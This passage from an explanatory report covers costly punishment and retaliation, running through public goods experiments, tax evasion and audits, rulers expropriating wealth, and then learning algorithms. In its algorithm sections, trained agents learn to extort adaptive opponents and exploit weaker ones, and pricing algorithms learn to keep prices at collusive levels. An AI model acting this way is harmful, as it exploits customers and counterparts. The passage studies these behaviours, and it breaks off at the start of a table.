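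Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, so an initial unwillingness to cooperate can't explain the differences between cities. It is harder to tell whether punishing contributors caused the low contributions. In the cities where students went on to do this most, contributions were already low in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished. Students there may have expected the punishment.

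Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people more readily excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This is only a correlation across 16 groups of students, but it suggests that private retaliation works worst where courts and police are weak, which is where victims most need an alternative to them. Herrmann and colleagues see this as a reason why modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state.

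### Does this happen outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala accepted the laboratory results but argued in 2012 that they don't explain cooperation in ordinary life. Anthropologists' accounts of small societies contain few cases of individuals making a large sacrifice to punish a free rider. People in these societies rely more on gossip, ridicule and exclusion, which require little sacrifice from each participant, and they often act together.

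Gächter replied that if the threat of punishment works, punishment should be rare in the field, as it was in the later rounds of the fifty-round game. This is a fair answer to the claim that punishment must be weak because it is rare, but it makes the theory hard to test, since punishment would be just as rare if people feared revenge or cooperated for some other reason. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) showed that a short message appealing to players' goodwill could produce high cooperation over many rounds with no punishment available. So a group that cooperates without punishing anyone isn't evidence that the threat of punishment works.

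Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis studied punishment outside the laboratory by having assistants break norms on purpose in the main metro station in Athens. The assistants dropped litter or blocked the escalator in front of strangers. Some passengers confronted them, which shows that costly punishment of strangers exists outside the laboratory, but most did not, partly because they feared counter-punishment. Athens was also among the cities with the most antisocial punishment in the 16-city experiment, so its passengers may have been unusually wary.

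A 2016 field experiment co-authored by Bettina Rockenbach compared bystanders' reactions to small and larger littering violations. Bystanders were no more likely to punish the larger ones, and they worried more about how the violator would respond. In Fehr and Gächter's laboratory experiments, by contrast, punishment rose steeply with the size of the offence. If the field result holds more widely, private punishment gives the least protection against the most serious exploitation. However, littering is very different from seizing someone's property, and victims have stronger reasons to resist than bystanders do.

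### Threats that worked without being carried out

The clearest case comes from the six stable groups in Fehr and Gächter's experiment that first played without punishment. All six contributed more in round eleven, when they could first punish, than in round one. No player had yet seen anyone punish, so they must have been responding to what they expected.

Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a free rider who had given 2 tokens when the rest gave about 16. The students rated their own anger at 5.7 out of 7 on average. When they imagined being the free rider, they expected anger of 6.3, so their expectations were, if anything, too pessimistic. Both figures were about two points lower when everyone in the group had given little, so the threat of anger was weaker in those groups.

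The threat of punishment can also work when nobody sees it carried out. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak hid all punishments from players until the end of the experiment. Players punished slightly more than in ordinary games and earned slightly more. Since the targets couldn't learn from punishments they hadn't seen, any deterrent effect had to come from how they expected others to act.

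People differ in how they respond to such a threat. *Individual differences in behavioural inhibition explain free riding in public good games* describes an experiment in which players were told they might be fined if they contributed less than the others. In one block of games, no one was fined. Behavioural inhibition, a personality trait linked to anxiety about possible punishment, partly explained who kept free riding in that block.

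Experience also affected contributions. In the last round of Fehr and Gächter's game, stable and changing groups faced identical incentives, but stable groups contributed 18.2 tokens and changing groups 12.3. The stable groups had spent nine rounds establishing what they expected of one another, punishing heavily early on to do so. The threat of punishment can also enforce harmful expectations. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) used a version of the game in which contributing was inefficient and found that punishment helped maintain a norm of contributing.

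In all these cases, a would-be free rider had little or no way to take revenge. Fehr and Gächter shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so players couldn't follow a particular opponent from round to round. Fudenberg and Pathak's players didn't find out about a punishment until it was too late to respond. In the experiment with fines, a computer decided who had contributed too little, so threats of revenge couldn't affect the decision.

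## Records of taxpayers and states: evasion, taxation and expropriation

An income tax is a national public goods game, except that a tax office with paid staff and legal powers punishes evaders. No taxpayer bears the cost of punishment alone, and evaders have little chance to retaliate.

### Why evasion looks profitable

Tax evasion means breaking the law to pay less tax, usually by hiding income. In 1972, the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled it as a gamble. Suppose a plumber earns $10,000 in cash and the tax rate is 30%. Hiding the money saves him $3,000. If the tax office finds it, he owes the tax plus an equal fine, which leaves him $3,000 worse off than if he had declared it. With a 1% chance of discovery, hiding the money gains him $2,940 on average. The average gain falls to zero when the chance of discovery reaches 50%.

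A dislike of risk doesn't explain honesty at these odds. To report honestly for that reason, the plumber would have to mind losing $3,000 ninety-nine times as much as he enjoys gaining it. In Allingham and Sandmo's model, even a very cautious taxpayer hides some income whenever the expected payment on a hidden dollar is less than the tax on a declared one. Here the expected payment is 0.6 cents and the tax is 30 cents.

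Yet most people pay most of their tax. They may be honest, or their chance of being caught may be higher than 1%. Employers report wages to the tax office and banks report interest, so a computer can find a hidden wage without an audit. If the chance of discovery is 95%, a taxpayer who hides $10,000 of wages loses $2,700 on average.

### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, tested these explanations on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Inspectors thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, the researchers randomly chose people from both halves to receive letters warning of an audit.

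The audits found almost no evasion of income that a third party had also reported, but substantial evasion of income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most income in Denmark, so evasion was modest overall. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income the following year. Neither changed how much third-party-reported income people declared, since they already declared almost all of it.

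The difference between the two kinds of income is consistent with taxpayers gambling on not being caught, but it could also reflect a difference in character, since less honest people may choose trades that pay in cash. The letters are better evidence because their recipients were chosen at random. Some taxpayers declared more only because they expected an audit, so they had been evading when they thought it was safe.

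American figures show the same pattern. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy but misreport about 55% of income subject to little or no third-party reporting. They still declare almost half of this income, far more than we would expect if evasion were simply a gamble with a low chance of discovery. They may do so out of honesty, because they overestimate the chance of an audit, or because they expect that declaring no income from a busy shop would attract one.

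### How much tax goes unpaid

The IRS (2024), the American tax agency, projected that taxpayers had paid about 85% of the tax due for 2022 voluntarily and on time, which left $696 billion unpaid. Of that, $539 billion was tax that taxpayers had understated on returns filed on time, $94 billion was tax they had reported but not paid on time, and $63 billion was owed by those who had not filed on time. The IRS expected late payments and enforcement to bring in $90 billion of the unpaid tax.

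This gap includes more than evasion, because people also make mistakes and run out of money. *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, estimated the annual loss from fraud alone at $116 billion to $304 billion. Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* puts that at about 2% to 6% of the tax owed. The head of the IRS objected that GAO had defined fraud too broadly.

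The IRS also reported that compliance had held steady at 85%, but its method partly guarantees this result. It estimated taxpayers' behaviour from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016 and projected it forward, so the figure would not reflect any later change in people's willingness to cheat.

Recent cuts at the IRS may provide a better test. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the agency's audit and collection staff fell by almost 10,000 between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, to 17,517, and that audit revenue fell by 35% in fiscal 2025. In Hindustan Times' *America's New Tax Mantra*, tax lawyers say more taxpayers seem eager to cheat, though people who consult tax lawyers are not typical taxpayers. If Americans respond as Danes did, they will keep declaring their wages, and the losses will come from self-reported income. Nobody can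 check this yet, because the IRS has delayed its next tax gap estimate. The 2022 figure was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

### Legal avoidance

Tax avoidance means paying less tax without breaking the law, for example by moving to a state with lower taxes or shifting income into a year with a lower rate. AI agents in a simulated economy have also learned to shift income this way. Avoidance brings no fine, so a taxpayer only has to compare the saving with the adviser's fee and the inconvenience. The government can respond by changing the law, but it can't punish those who used the old one.

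Kleven and colleagues found that higher tax rates increased evasion of self-reported income, but that this effect was small compared with legal avoidance and other changes in behaviour. Taxpayers may therefore refrain from evasion because they can reduce their tax legally, not because they are honest or fear punishment.

### Seizing wealth or taxing it

No tax office can punish a ruler who takes too much. Suppose the ruler's subjects own wealth worth 100, and the ruler can either seize it all at once or collect 5 a year in tax forever, starting now. The tax income is worth 5/(1 − δ), where δ is the ruler's yearly discount factor.

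| Ruler's discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of seizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.96 | 125 | 100 |

A small difference in patience therefore decides whether the owners keep their property. The ruler's δ includes the chance of still being in power next year. A ruler who values next year's revenue at 98% of this year's, but has a one-in-ten chance of losing power each year, has a δ of about 0.88. The taxes are worth only 42 to this ruler. Seizure is less tempting when owners can hide their wealth or flee with it. If the ruler could seize only 60, taxing would be more profitable at any δ above about 0.92.

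A patient ruler may hold back even when no one would retaliate, because seizing and spending the whole stock leaves nothing to tax later.

The table assumes that a seized stock produces nothing more. If the ruler can earn 8 a year from a seized mine, seizing it is better than taxing it for 5 a year at every δ. Patience therefore protects owners only if the ruler needs them to keep the property productive. The same condition matters for whether AI agents would leave humans their property.

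### How much a selfish ruler takes

In 1996, the economists Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson asked what tax rate a selfish ruler with a secure hold on power would choose. The answer depends on how much taxes discourage work and investment. Suppose output is 100 without tax and falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax. A 100% tax then raises nothing. The ruler collects the most at 50%, which halves output and raises 25.

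Working less is a form of retaliation, like the billionaires' departure from California, and it limits exploitation but doesn't end it. The ruler also has some interest in his subjects' prosperity because he collects half of any extra output. He will pay for a road that costs 1 if it adds at least 2 to output.

McGuire and Olson applied the same reasoning to majorities. A majority that earns 40% of all income and keeps all the tax revenue does best with a tax rate of about 17%, because it pays the tax too and its own earnings shrink as the rate rises. If the majority earns half of all income or more, its best rate is zero. A selfish majority may therefore choose not to tax for redistribution even if nobody threatens it.

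This result depends on everyone paying the same rate, so it doesn't explain why a majority would vote against a tax like California's Proposition 40. The majority would have paid nothing and could have lost only through the billionaires' response.

### Agreements with foreign investors

A foreign company that has built a factory can't easily move it out of the country, and usually no court can stop the local government from seizing it. In Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall's 1994 model of this problem, a company invests repeatedly, and the government can seize the output in any period. An agreement lasts only if the government always prefers keeping it to breaking it.

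Suppose output is 100 a year and the company leaves for good if the government seizes it. At δ = 0.9, the government needs a share of at least 10 a year, because 10 a year forever is worth the 100 it could seize. At δ = 0.6, it needs at least 40.

The company can reduce the temptation by paying later. Suppose it offers the government nothing in the first year and 11.1 a year afterwards. At δ = 0.9 this promise is also worth 100, so the government doesn't gain by seizing the first year's output. From the second year on, the agreement is worth 111 to the government, and the company can safely expand output to 111. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the fear of seizure therefore keeps investment below the efficient level at first, even if no seizure ever takes place, and investment grows as the government has more to lose.

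### Robbing one merchant at a time

A ruler who wouldn't rob everybody may still gain by robbing a few. Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast analysed this problem in 1994 for medieval rulers and foreign merchants. Suppose a ruler can take goods worth 10 from any visiting merchant. A hundred merchants come each year and pay tolls that average 2 each after the cost of protecting them, but the least active merchants pay only 0.5.

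At δ = 0.9, the future tolls of one of the least active merchants are worth 4.5, so the ruler gains by robbing him if only the victim stays away afterwards. If all hundred merchants stay away, the ruler loses 1,800, which is more than the 1,000 he could take by robbing everyone. As trade grows, the threat of losing only the victim's trade deters the ruler less, because at the most profitable volume of trade one more merchant adds almost nothing to his income.

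News of the robbery isn't enough to bring about a boycott. A boycott makes goods scarce and prices high, so any merchant who returns can expect large profits. The ruler badly needs trade by then, which makes his promise to protect that merchant believable. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argue that merchants formed guilds partly to punish members who broke boycotts. In 1358 the Hanseatic League, an association of mostly north German trading towns, banned trade with Flanders and threatened to expel any member that disobeyed. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast say that Bruges offered privileges to Cologne, a member town, which refused them, and that Bruges came to terms in 1360.

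The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie disputes this view of guilds, arguing that they mainly kept out competitors and that merchants often traded safely without them. Both accounts could be right about Bruges, since a guild that can hold a boycott together can also enforce a monopoly.

### When the ruler robs only some citizens

Citizens have the same difficulty uniting against their own government. In Weingast's 1997 model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and has to back down only if both resist. Suppose the ruler can take 3 from either group each year, and a group loses 1 by resisting. If he robs both, each group gains 2 overall when they resist together, so each only needs to trust that the other will resist too. If he robs only group A, group B would lose 1 by helping group A recover its property.

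Group B may still help A if it expects to need help later. If refusing would mean that B loses 3 a year from next year on, B does at least as well by resisting when δ is at least 0.25. But the ruler can also rob A alone every year, while B does nothing because it never expects to be next. Both patterns are equilibria, and the ruler makes the second more likely by sharing some of the proceeds with B.

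Weingast argues that a constitution can help citizens resist a ruler together because it settles in advance which acts they should resist. This only works if people believe that others will resist too. A ruler who starts by taking from a small and unpopular group can expect less resistance than one who takes the same total from everyone.

### Seizures of foreign companies

Foreign owners are an obvious target because they can't vote in the country where they invest. In *Sovereign Theft*, Tomz and Wright (2008) compiled a record of expropriations and government defaults from 1929 to 2004. They used an inventory by Stephen Kobrin, a specialist in political risk, for expropriations from 1960 to 1979, and other researchers' lists for later years.

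Following Kobrin, they counted four kinds of act as expropriation: taking ownership of a foreign company, forcing its owners to sell, taking control without claiming ownership, and compelling the company to accept a substantially different contract. They included these acts even when the government paid compensation, so their definition is broader than taking property without agreed payment. They covered only countries that had received direct investment from the United States.

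Expropriations peaked in the 1970s, with smaller surges in the 1960s and in the last years of the record. Defaults were most common in the 1930s and the 1980s. Governments seized mining and oil companies more readily than others, and the timing of seizures followed mineral prices. The seizure calculation offers one reason, which is that a mine can't be moved, and if local workers have learned to run it, the government can keep earning from it after the owner has gone. A factory that depends on parts or managers from its parent company is worth much less to the government.

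#### Good times or bad

According to the theory, a government may seize a foreign company out of opportunism in a boom, when there is most to take, or out of desperation in a slump, when it most needs the money. In Tomz and Wright's model, the choice depends on how strongly leaders dislike risk, which is usually measured by relative risk aversion. Leaders seize in good times if this measure is below 1 and in bad times if it is above 1, while at exactly 1 the two motives cancel out.

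Default is different because a debt is a fixed sum. Repaying it takes a larger share of income in a slump, so in the model every kind of leader is more tempted to default in bad times.

The record gives some support to the view that governments expropriate opportunistically. Expropriations surged in the 1970s, when commodity-exporting developing countries were doing well, and governments have tended to seize less during financial crises. But the surge began before commodity prices soared, so higher prices can't be the whole explanation.

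#### What the seizing governments lost

A government that seizes a company may lose future investment, but investors, like Greif's merchants, are tempted to break a boycott, because a country short of capital offers high returns to anyone who comes back after others have withdrawn. In 1989, the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff pointed out that a government that defaults on its debt can put the money it owed into foreign banks and draw on it in bad years, which replaces much of what borrowing would have done. Lenders can then deter default only if those banks also refuse its deposits. Boycotts may work better for direct investment, because few companies may have the skills the country needs.

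Tomz and Wright used the timing of seizures and defaults to infer how widely investors retaliate. If one seizure turned lenders as well as companies against a government, the government would have no reason to keep paying its debts, so it should seize and default together to get both gains for one punishment. In their simulations of this kind of retaliation, seizures and defaults almost always coincided. In the historical record, they came in alternating waves, which suggests that investors mostly retaliated against the kind of breach that had hurt them.

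Countries that seized investors' assets often also defaulted on their debts, though usually at different times. Between 1929 and 2004, nearly 70% of countries did either both or neither. A pattern this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand cases. Some governments are evidently more willing than others to break agreements, yet many of them found new investors to exploit.

But Tomz and Wright also consider another explanation for the alternating waves of seizures and defaults. Governments may have taken whatever form of foreign capital was most common at the time. Direct investment made up a larger share of foreign capital in developing countries in the 1970s, when seizures peaked. Foreigners then turned increasingly to lending, and defaults followed in the 1980s. If this explanation is right, the waves are weak evidence of how widely investors retaliate.

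Combining loans and direct investment can also protect investors. In another of Tomz and Wright's simulations, a government that broke one kind of agreement lost only the benefits of that kind. When it could use both kinds of capital, it almost never seized investments or defaulted on loans, because the stock of each was too small to be worth the loss. Only the most risk-averse leaders ever did either, in at most 4% of cases.

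Before the Second World War, governments occasionally used force to help their citizens recover direct investments, but they did not do the same for holders of foreign bonds. In a study covering three centuries, Tomz found no evidence that creditors' governments explicitly used trade sanctions to punish default. Trade has fallen after defaults, but later research found that the falls didn't match which countries held the debt, which suggests that they weren't sanctions.

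### Why the motives are hard to separate

Governments also seize companies for reasons that have little to do with national income. Nationalist feeling contributed to the Latin American expropriations of the 1970s, and a leader may gain support from a seizure that makes the country poorer. *Expropriation of foreign direct investments*, an article in *Public Choice*, tested whether governments chose their targets by weighing the costs and benefits to the nation, and found no support for this. Political self-interest explained the evidence better, at least for seizures across many industries. A government acting in its own political interest might ignore retaliation that falls on its citizens but respond to retaliation that threatens its hold on power.

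It is even harder to explain why a government did not seize anything. It may have feared losing investment, earned more from taxes, lacked the engineers to run a mine, or believed in private property. The decline in seizures after the 1970s is just as hard to interpret, because governments had already taken many of the most tempting assets and the debt crisis increased their need for foreign capital.

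The Danish researchers could separate fear from honesty because they chose at random who received a threat. Investors, by contrast, avoid countries where they expect to lose their property, so the governments most willing to seize it may have had little to take. If a government has no recorded seizures, the reason could therefore be either a lack of investment or fear of retaliation.

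## Computer experiments with learning algorithms

An observer can't tell why a government didn't seize a mine, but researchers can inspect a learning algorithm's whole strategy, including its responses to moves no opponent has made. They can also repeat the training with different opponents to see whether a different strategy emerges.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a strategy by trial and error instead of being given one. It chooses actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually chooses the better-rewarded actions more often. It also has to try some actions at random to learn what rewards they bring.

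### Why independent learners often defect

Suppose two such programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the running example. At first both choose at random. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, cooperating yields 1.5 per round on average and defecting yields 3, so both learn to defect. Once both usually defect, a program that cooperates usually gets 0 instead of 1, so it goes back to defecting.

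Computer scientists call this independent learning. Each program treats the other as part of a fixed environment, although the other is learning too. A program that played tit-for-tat for long enough could teach the other to cooperate, and would then earn 3 a round instead of 1. An independent learner doesn't take this benefit into account, because it estimates what each move earns against the opponent as it is now. Some independent learners still avoid mutual defection, and the pricing algorithms discussed below are a well-known example.

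### Learning to influence another learner

In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account how its own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with a method called LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and V₁ the first agent's expected payoff. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), holding θ₂ fixed. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

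V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because what the opponent learns depends on how the first agent plays. If the first agent rewards cooperation, the opponent's next step is towards cooperation, and LOLA counts this as a gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat.

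LOLA assumes that the opponent is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *LOQA* (2024) describes one successor that tries to remove this inconsistency and another that blends LOLA with a more stable method. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes M-FOS, a later method that treats a long stretch of the opponent's learning as a single game. The shaping agent learns from experience how its actions affect what the opponent learns.

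*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a more recent method, Advantage Alignment, for designing agents that influence how an opponent learns. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the agent's usual play would. The method scores each action by the agent's own advantage plus a second term, which is the agent's accumulated past advantage multiplied by the opponent's advantage from the action. If the agent's past results have been good, the second term favours actions that help the opponent, and if they have been bad, it favours actions that hurt the opponent, so the agent ends up reciprocating.

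### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn to cooperate without built-in shaping. Earlier methods either assumed a particular learning rule for the opponent or divided the agents into fast learners and slow shapers.

The agents were small neural networks that could use the whole history of a game. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the payoffs were equivalent to those in the running example except that the sucker's payoff was −1. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one strategy with randomly drawn probabilities. It had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it faced.

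The researchers trained agents with A2C, a standard technique, and with PPI, in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and favours moves with higher predicted payoffs. They repeated the training from ten random starting points, and the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

To find out why, the researchers reproduced the process in stages.

1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best reply. Its network did not change during the game, so the adaptation came entirely from the record of earlier rounds.
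2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent adapted like the victims in Press and Dyson's theory.
3. They trained two of the resulting extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and further training strengthened the change from one game to the next.

Press and Dyson's extortioners end up defecting against each other because their strategies are fixed, but the extortioners in these experiments also adapt, so each partly gives in to the other.

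The results for these stages are less consistent than those for the full experiment. On the scale of the running example, the extortioner trained with PPI earned about 2.8 points a round, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The one trained with A2C earned about 3.5, but Weis and colleagues suspect it had found a complicated way to exploit its particular victim rather than a regular extortion strategy. When two A2C extortioners trained together, they first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection.

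The researchers also ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of the setup to see whether it matters. When they removed the random memory-one strategies from training, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when they kept those strategies but told each agent at the start of the game whom it was facing. An agent with this information doesn't have to adapt to its opponent's moves, so the opponent can do little to influence it. Cooperation therefore depended on agents not knowing whom they faced, whereas in Adami and Hintze's simulations equalizers cooperated only because they recognised each other.

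Agents that learned to cooperate with each other still exploited weaker opponents. Partway through training, they defected heavily against memory-one strategies they had identified as different from tit-for-tat.

Every game had exactly 100 rounds, so backward induction predicts defection throughout. Weis and colleagues treat the games as a good approximation to endless ones for networks this small, but a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end. They also suggest, without testing it, that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since these models adapt to what they read during a conversation.

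### Algorithms that learn to charge high prices

Two firms that sell similar products face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but either can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Cooperating to keep prices high exploits their customers, so retaliating against a firm that undercuts can protect that exploitation.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to produce. Two firms that each maximised the current period's profit would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price each firm had charged, so its table had 15 ×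 15 × 15, or 3,375, cells.

After every period, each algorithm updated one cell. In the main experiment, the new estimate was a weighted average, with 85% weight on the old estimate and 15% on the profit just earned plus the next period's best available value, discounted by a factor of δ = 0.95. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and did so less often as training went on. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

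The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. Across 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, they still gained an average of 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing firms. Other rates of learning and exploration gave between 70% and 90%. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow the strategies they had learned. If the price had been 1.78, the rival cut its own to about 1.54 in response. Both then raised their prices gradually and in most cases returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the discounted profits of the firm that made it by 3% to 4% on average.

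No pair learned grim trigger, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to the algorithms' random price experiments, since these would have triggered the punishment. Changing the algorithms' patience had much the effect that the theory of retaliation predicts. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%.

### Punishment or incomplete learning?

Critics argue that prices may stay high because the algorithms never discover how to profit by cutting them. Random exploration declines during training, so an algorithm may never test a profitable series of cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls high prices "genuine collusion" when rewards and punishments sustain them, and "spurious collusion" when they last only because the algorithms fail to find profitable undercutting. It classifies one of its theoretical results as spurious.

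Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs, then switched learning off and examined the finished strategies. Rivals again appeared to punish price cuts, and a one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when one firm was forced to raise its price, the rival also responded with a price cut in 960 pairs, and prices then recovered in the same way. In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

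These findings weaken but don't refute the case that the algorithms punish each other, because a penal code can prescribe punishment for any departure from the expected price, including a rise. Calvano and colleagues also found that 92% of their pairs returned to the old prices from any starting point, which they interpreted as cooperation resuming after a punishment. They noted that after a small forced cut, both firms cut their prices further before raising them, which a simple drift back to the old price would not explain.

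A better test is whether any deviation would have been profitable, including a long series of price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each algorithm's best reply to its partner's finished strategy. The best reply earned 17.5% more on average than the algorithm's actual play, and both algorithms were already playing a best reply in only one pair. The partner's response made a single price cut unprofitable, but not a better-planned deviation, which the algorithms had never tried.

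The trained algorithms had passed up profitable chances to exploit their partners, but they made the opposite mistake against an unfamiliar opponent that retaliated reliably. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with a program that played grim trigger and began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation. According to Calvano and colleagues, grim trigger can sustain monopoly prices in this market when δ is above about 0.4. The algorithms were trained with a δ of 0.95, so undercutting was unprofitable.

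The figure of 17.5% is hard to reconcile with the original paper. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their pairs were playing best replies at the prices they charged, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation covered only one-step changes in strategy, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best reply. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their strategies stabilised, as in the original experiment, the average gain fell to 10.4%, which is still large, though five pairs is a small sample. The calculation also assumes that the partner has stopped learning, and a partner that kept learning might respond to repeated undercutting.

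Newer algorithms provide some evidence of genuine punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic, which learns about similar prices together instead of updating one table cell at a time. The algorithm reached high prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning, although the average profit gain was only about 30%. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests and profitable in the rest, though usually by very little. Frick tested only one-period cuts, so these results don't show whether a longer series would have been profitable.

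High prices alone are poor evidence of retaliation. Frick reports that another modern algorithm gained more than 80% of the extra monopoly profit in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) examines when spurious collusion arises among algorithms that have no memory of past prices and so cannot punish a price cut.

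The cause of high prices matters to regulators because a remedy for one cause may not work for another. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to the learning rule so that prices supported by threats can't last. That would do little about prices that stay high because nobody has tried to undercut them. Firms can also choose a retaliatory strategy deliberately. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that win-stay, lose-shift punishes price cuts but can return to high prices afterwards.

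### Evidence from petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not observe which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often, how much and how quickly each station changed its prices. Profit margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. The estimated increase for two-station markets was 38% in the 2021 draft and 28% in an earlier one.

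In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues also looked for signs of retaliation. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations adopted the software, which is consistent with slow learning. The stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but their response to price rises did not change in the same way. This looks more like retaliation than the simulated algorithms' behaviour does, since they responded to a rise much as they did to a cut. German stations must report price changes in real time, so a rival can detect almost every cut.

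However, a station may match a price cut simply to keep its customers. The researchers also couldn't inspect the software, so they don't know whether it learned this response or a programmer wrote it in. Software can also raise prices without retaliation. Fortune (2026) reports on a lawsuit that accuses the software company Kalibrate of helping Californian petrol stations fix prices. According to the lawsuit, one of Kalibrate's tools helps nearly all stations in an area raise prices at about the same time. If this is true, the shared tool coordinates the increases, and the stations need not have learned to punish each other.

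### The same payoffs with different opponents

Payoffs influence what these algorithms learn, since making the pricing algorithms less patient sharply reduced their profits. But training opponents also matter. When Weis and colleagues kept the payoffs the same and only removed random strategies from the opponents that agents met in training, the agents learned to defect instead of cooperate.

Pricing algorithms depend on their training partners in a similar way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from different training runs without letting them learn any further. With their original partners, the algorithms had raised prices 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With new partners, the figure was only 13%. The drop was just as large when both algorithms had come from pairs that charged the same price, so charging the same price in training was not enough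 to keep prices high.

Calvano and colleagues had also separated algorithms that had learned to collude, but let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Separation may therefore lower prices only briefly if the algorithms can keep learning.

Whether an agent adopts an exploitative strategy thus depends on the opponents it trained against as well as on the payoffs. An agent that has rarely met retaliation may exploit an opponent that is certain to retaliate, as most of the pricing algorithms did when they played against grim trigger. An agent that cooperates with its training partners may also exploit a stranger, so tests against familiar partners are weak evidence of how it will behave with new ones.

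## Controlled tests of language models in repeated games

Pricing algorithms learn a game by playing it many thousands of times. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained to predict text and then to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Researchers usually give it a game as a written description, or prompt, though its training text may have included a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. Controlled tests with these games are much smaller than simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench Arena, so researchers can often work out what each alternative strategy would have earned.

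### From grim trigger to several kinds of reciprocity

Elif Akata and colleagues published the best-known early tests, as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4 played ten-round games against other models and simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with cooperators, but after a single defection by the other player, it defected in every remaining round. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that its opponent might make mistakes.

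GPT-4's permanent defection looks like grim trigger, but it could also be exploitation. One of its opponents defected once and then cooperated no matter what GPT-4 did. With the payoffs from the running example, permanent defection earns 45 points over ten rounds against such an opponent, while tit-for-tat earns 29. The moves alone don't show whether GPT-4 was punishing the defection or exploiting an opponent that didn't retaliate.

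*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by asking models what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. The prompt called the two moves L and R, described the opponent as "another agent" and used the running payoffs. The researchers asked each question 50 times.

| Times the model cooperated, out of 50 | First round | After being exploited | After exploiting the other |
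|---|---|---|---|
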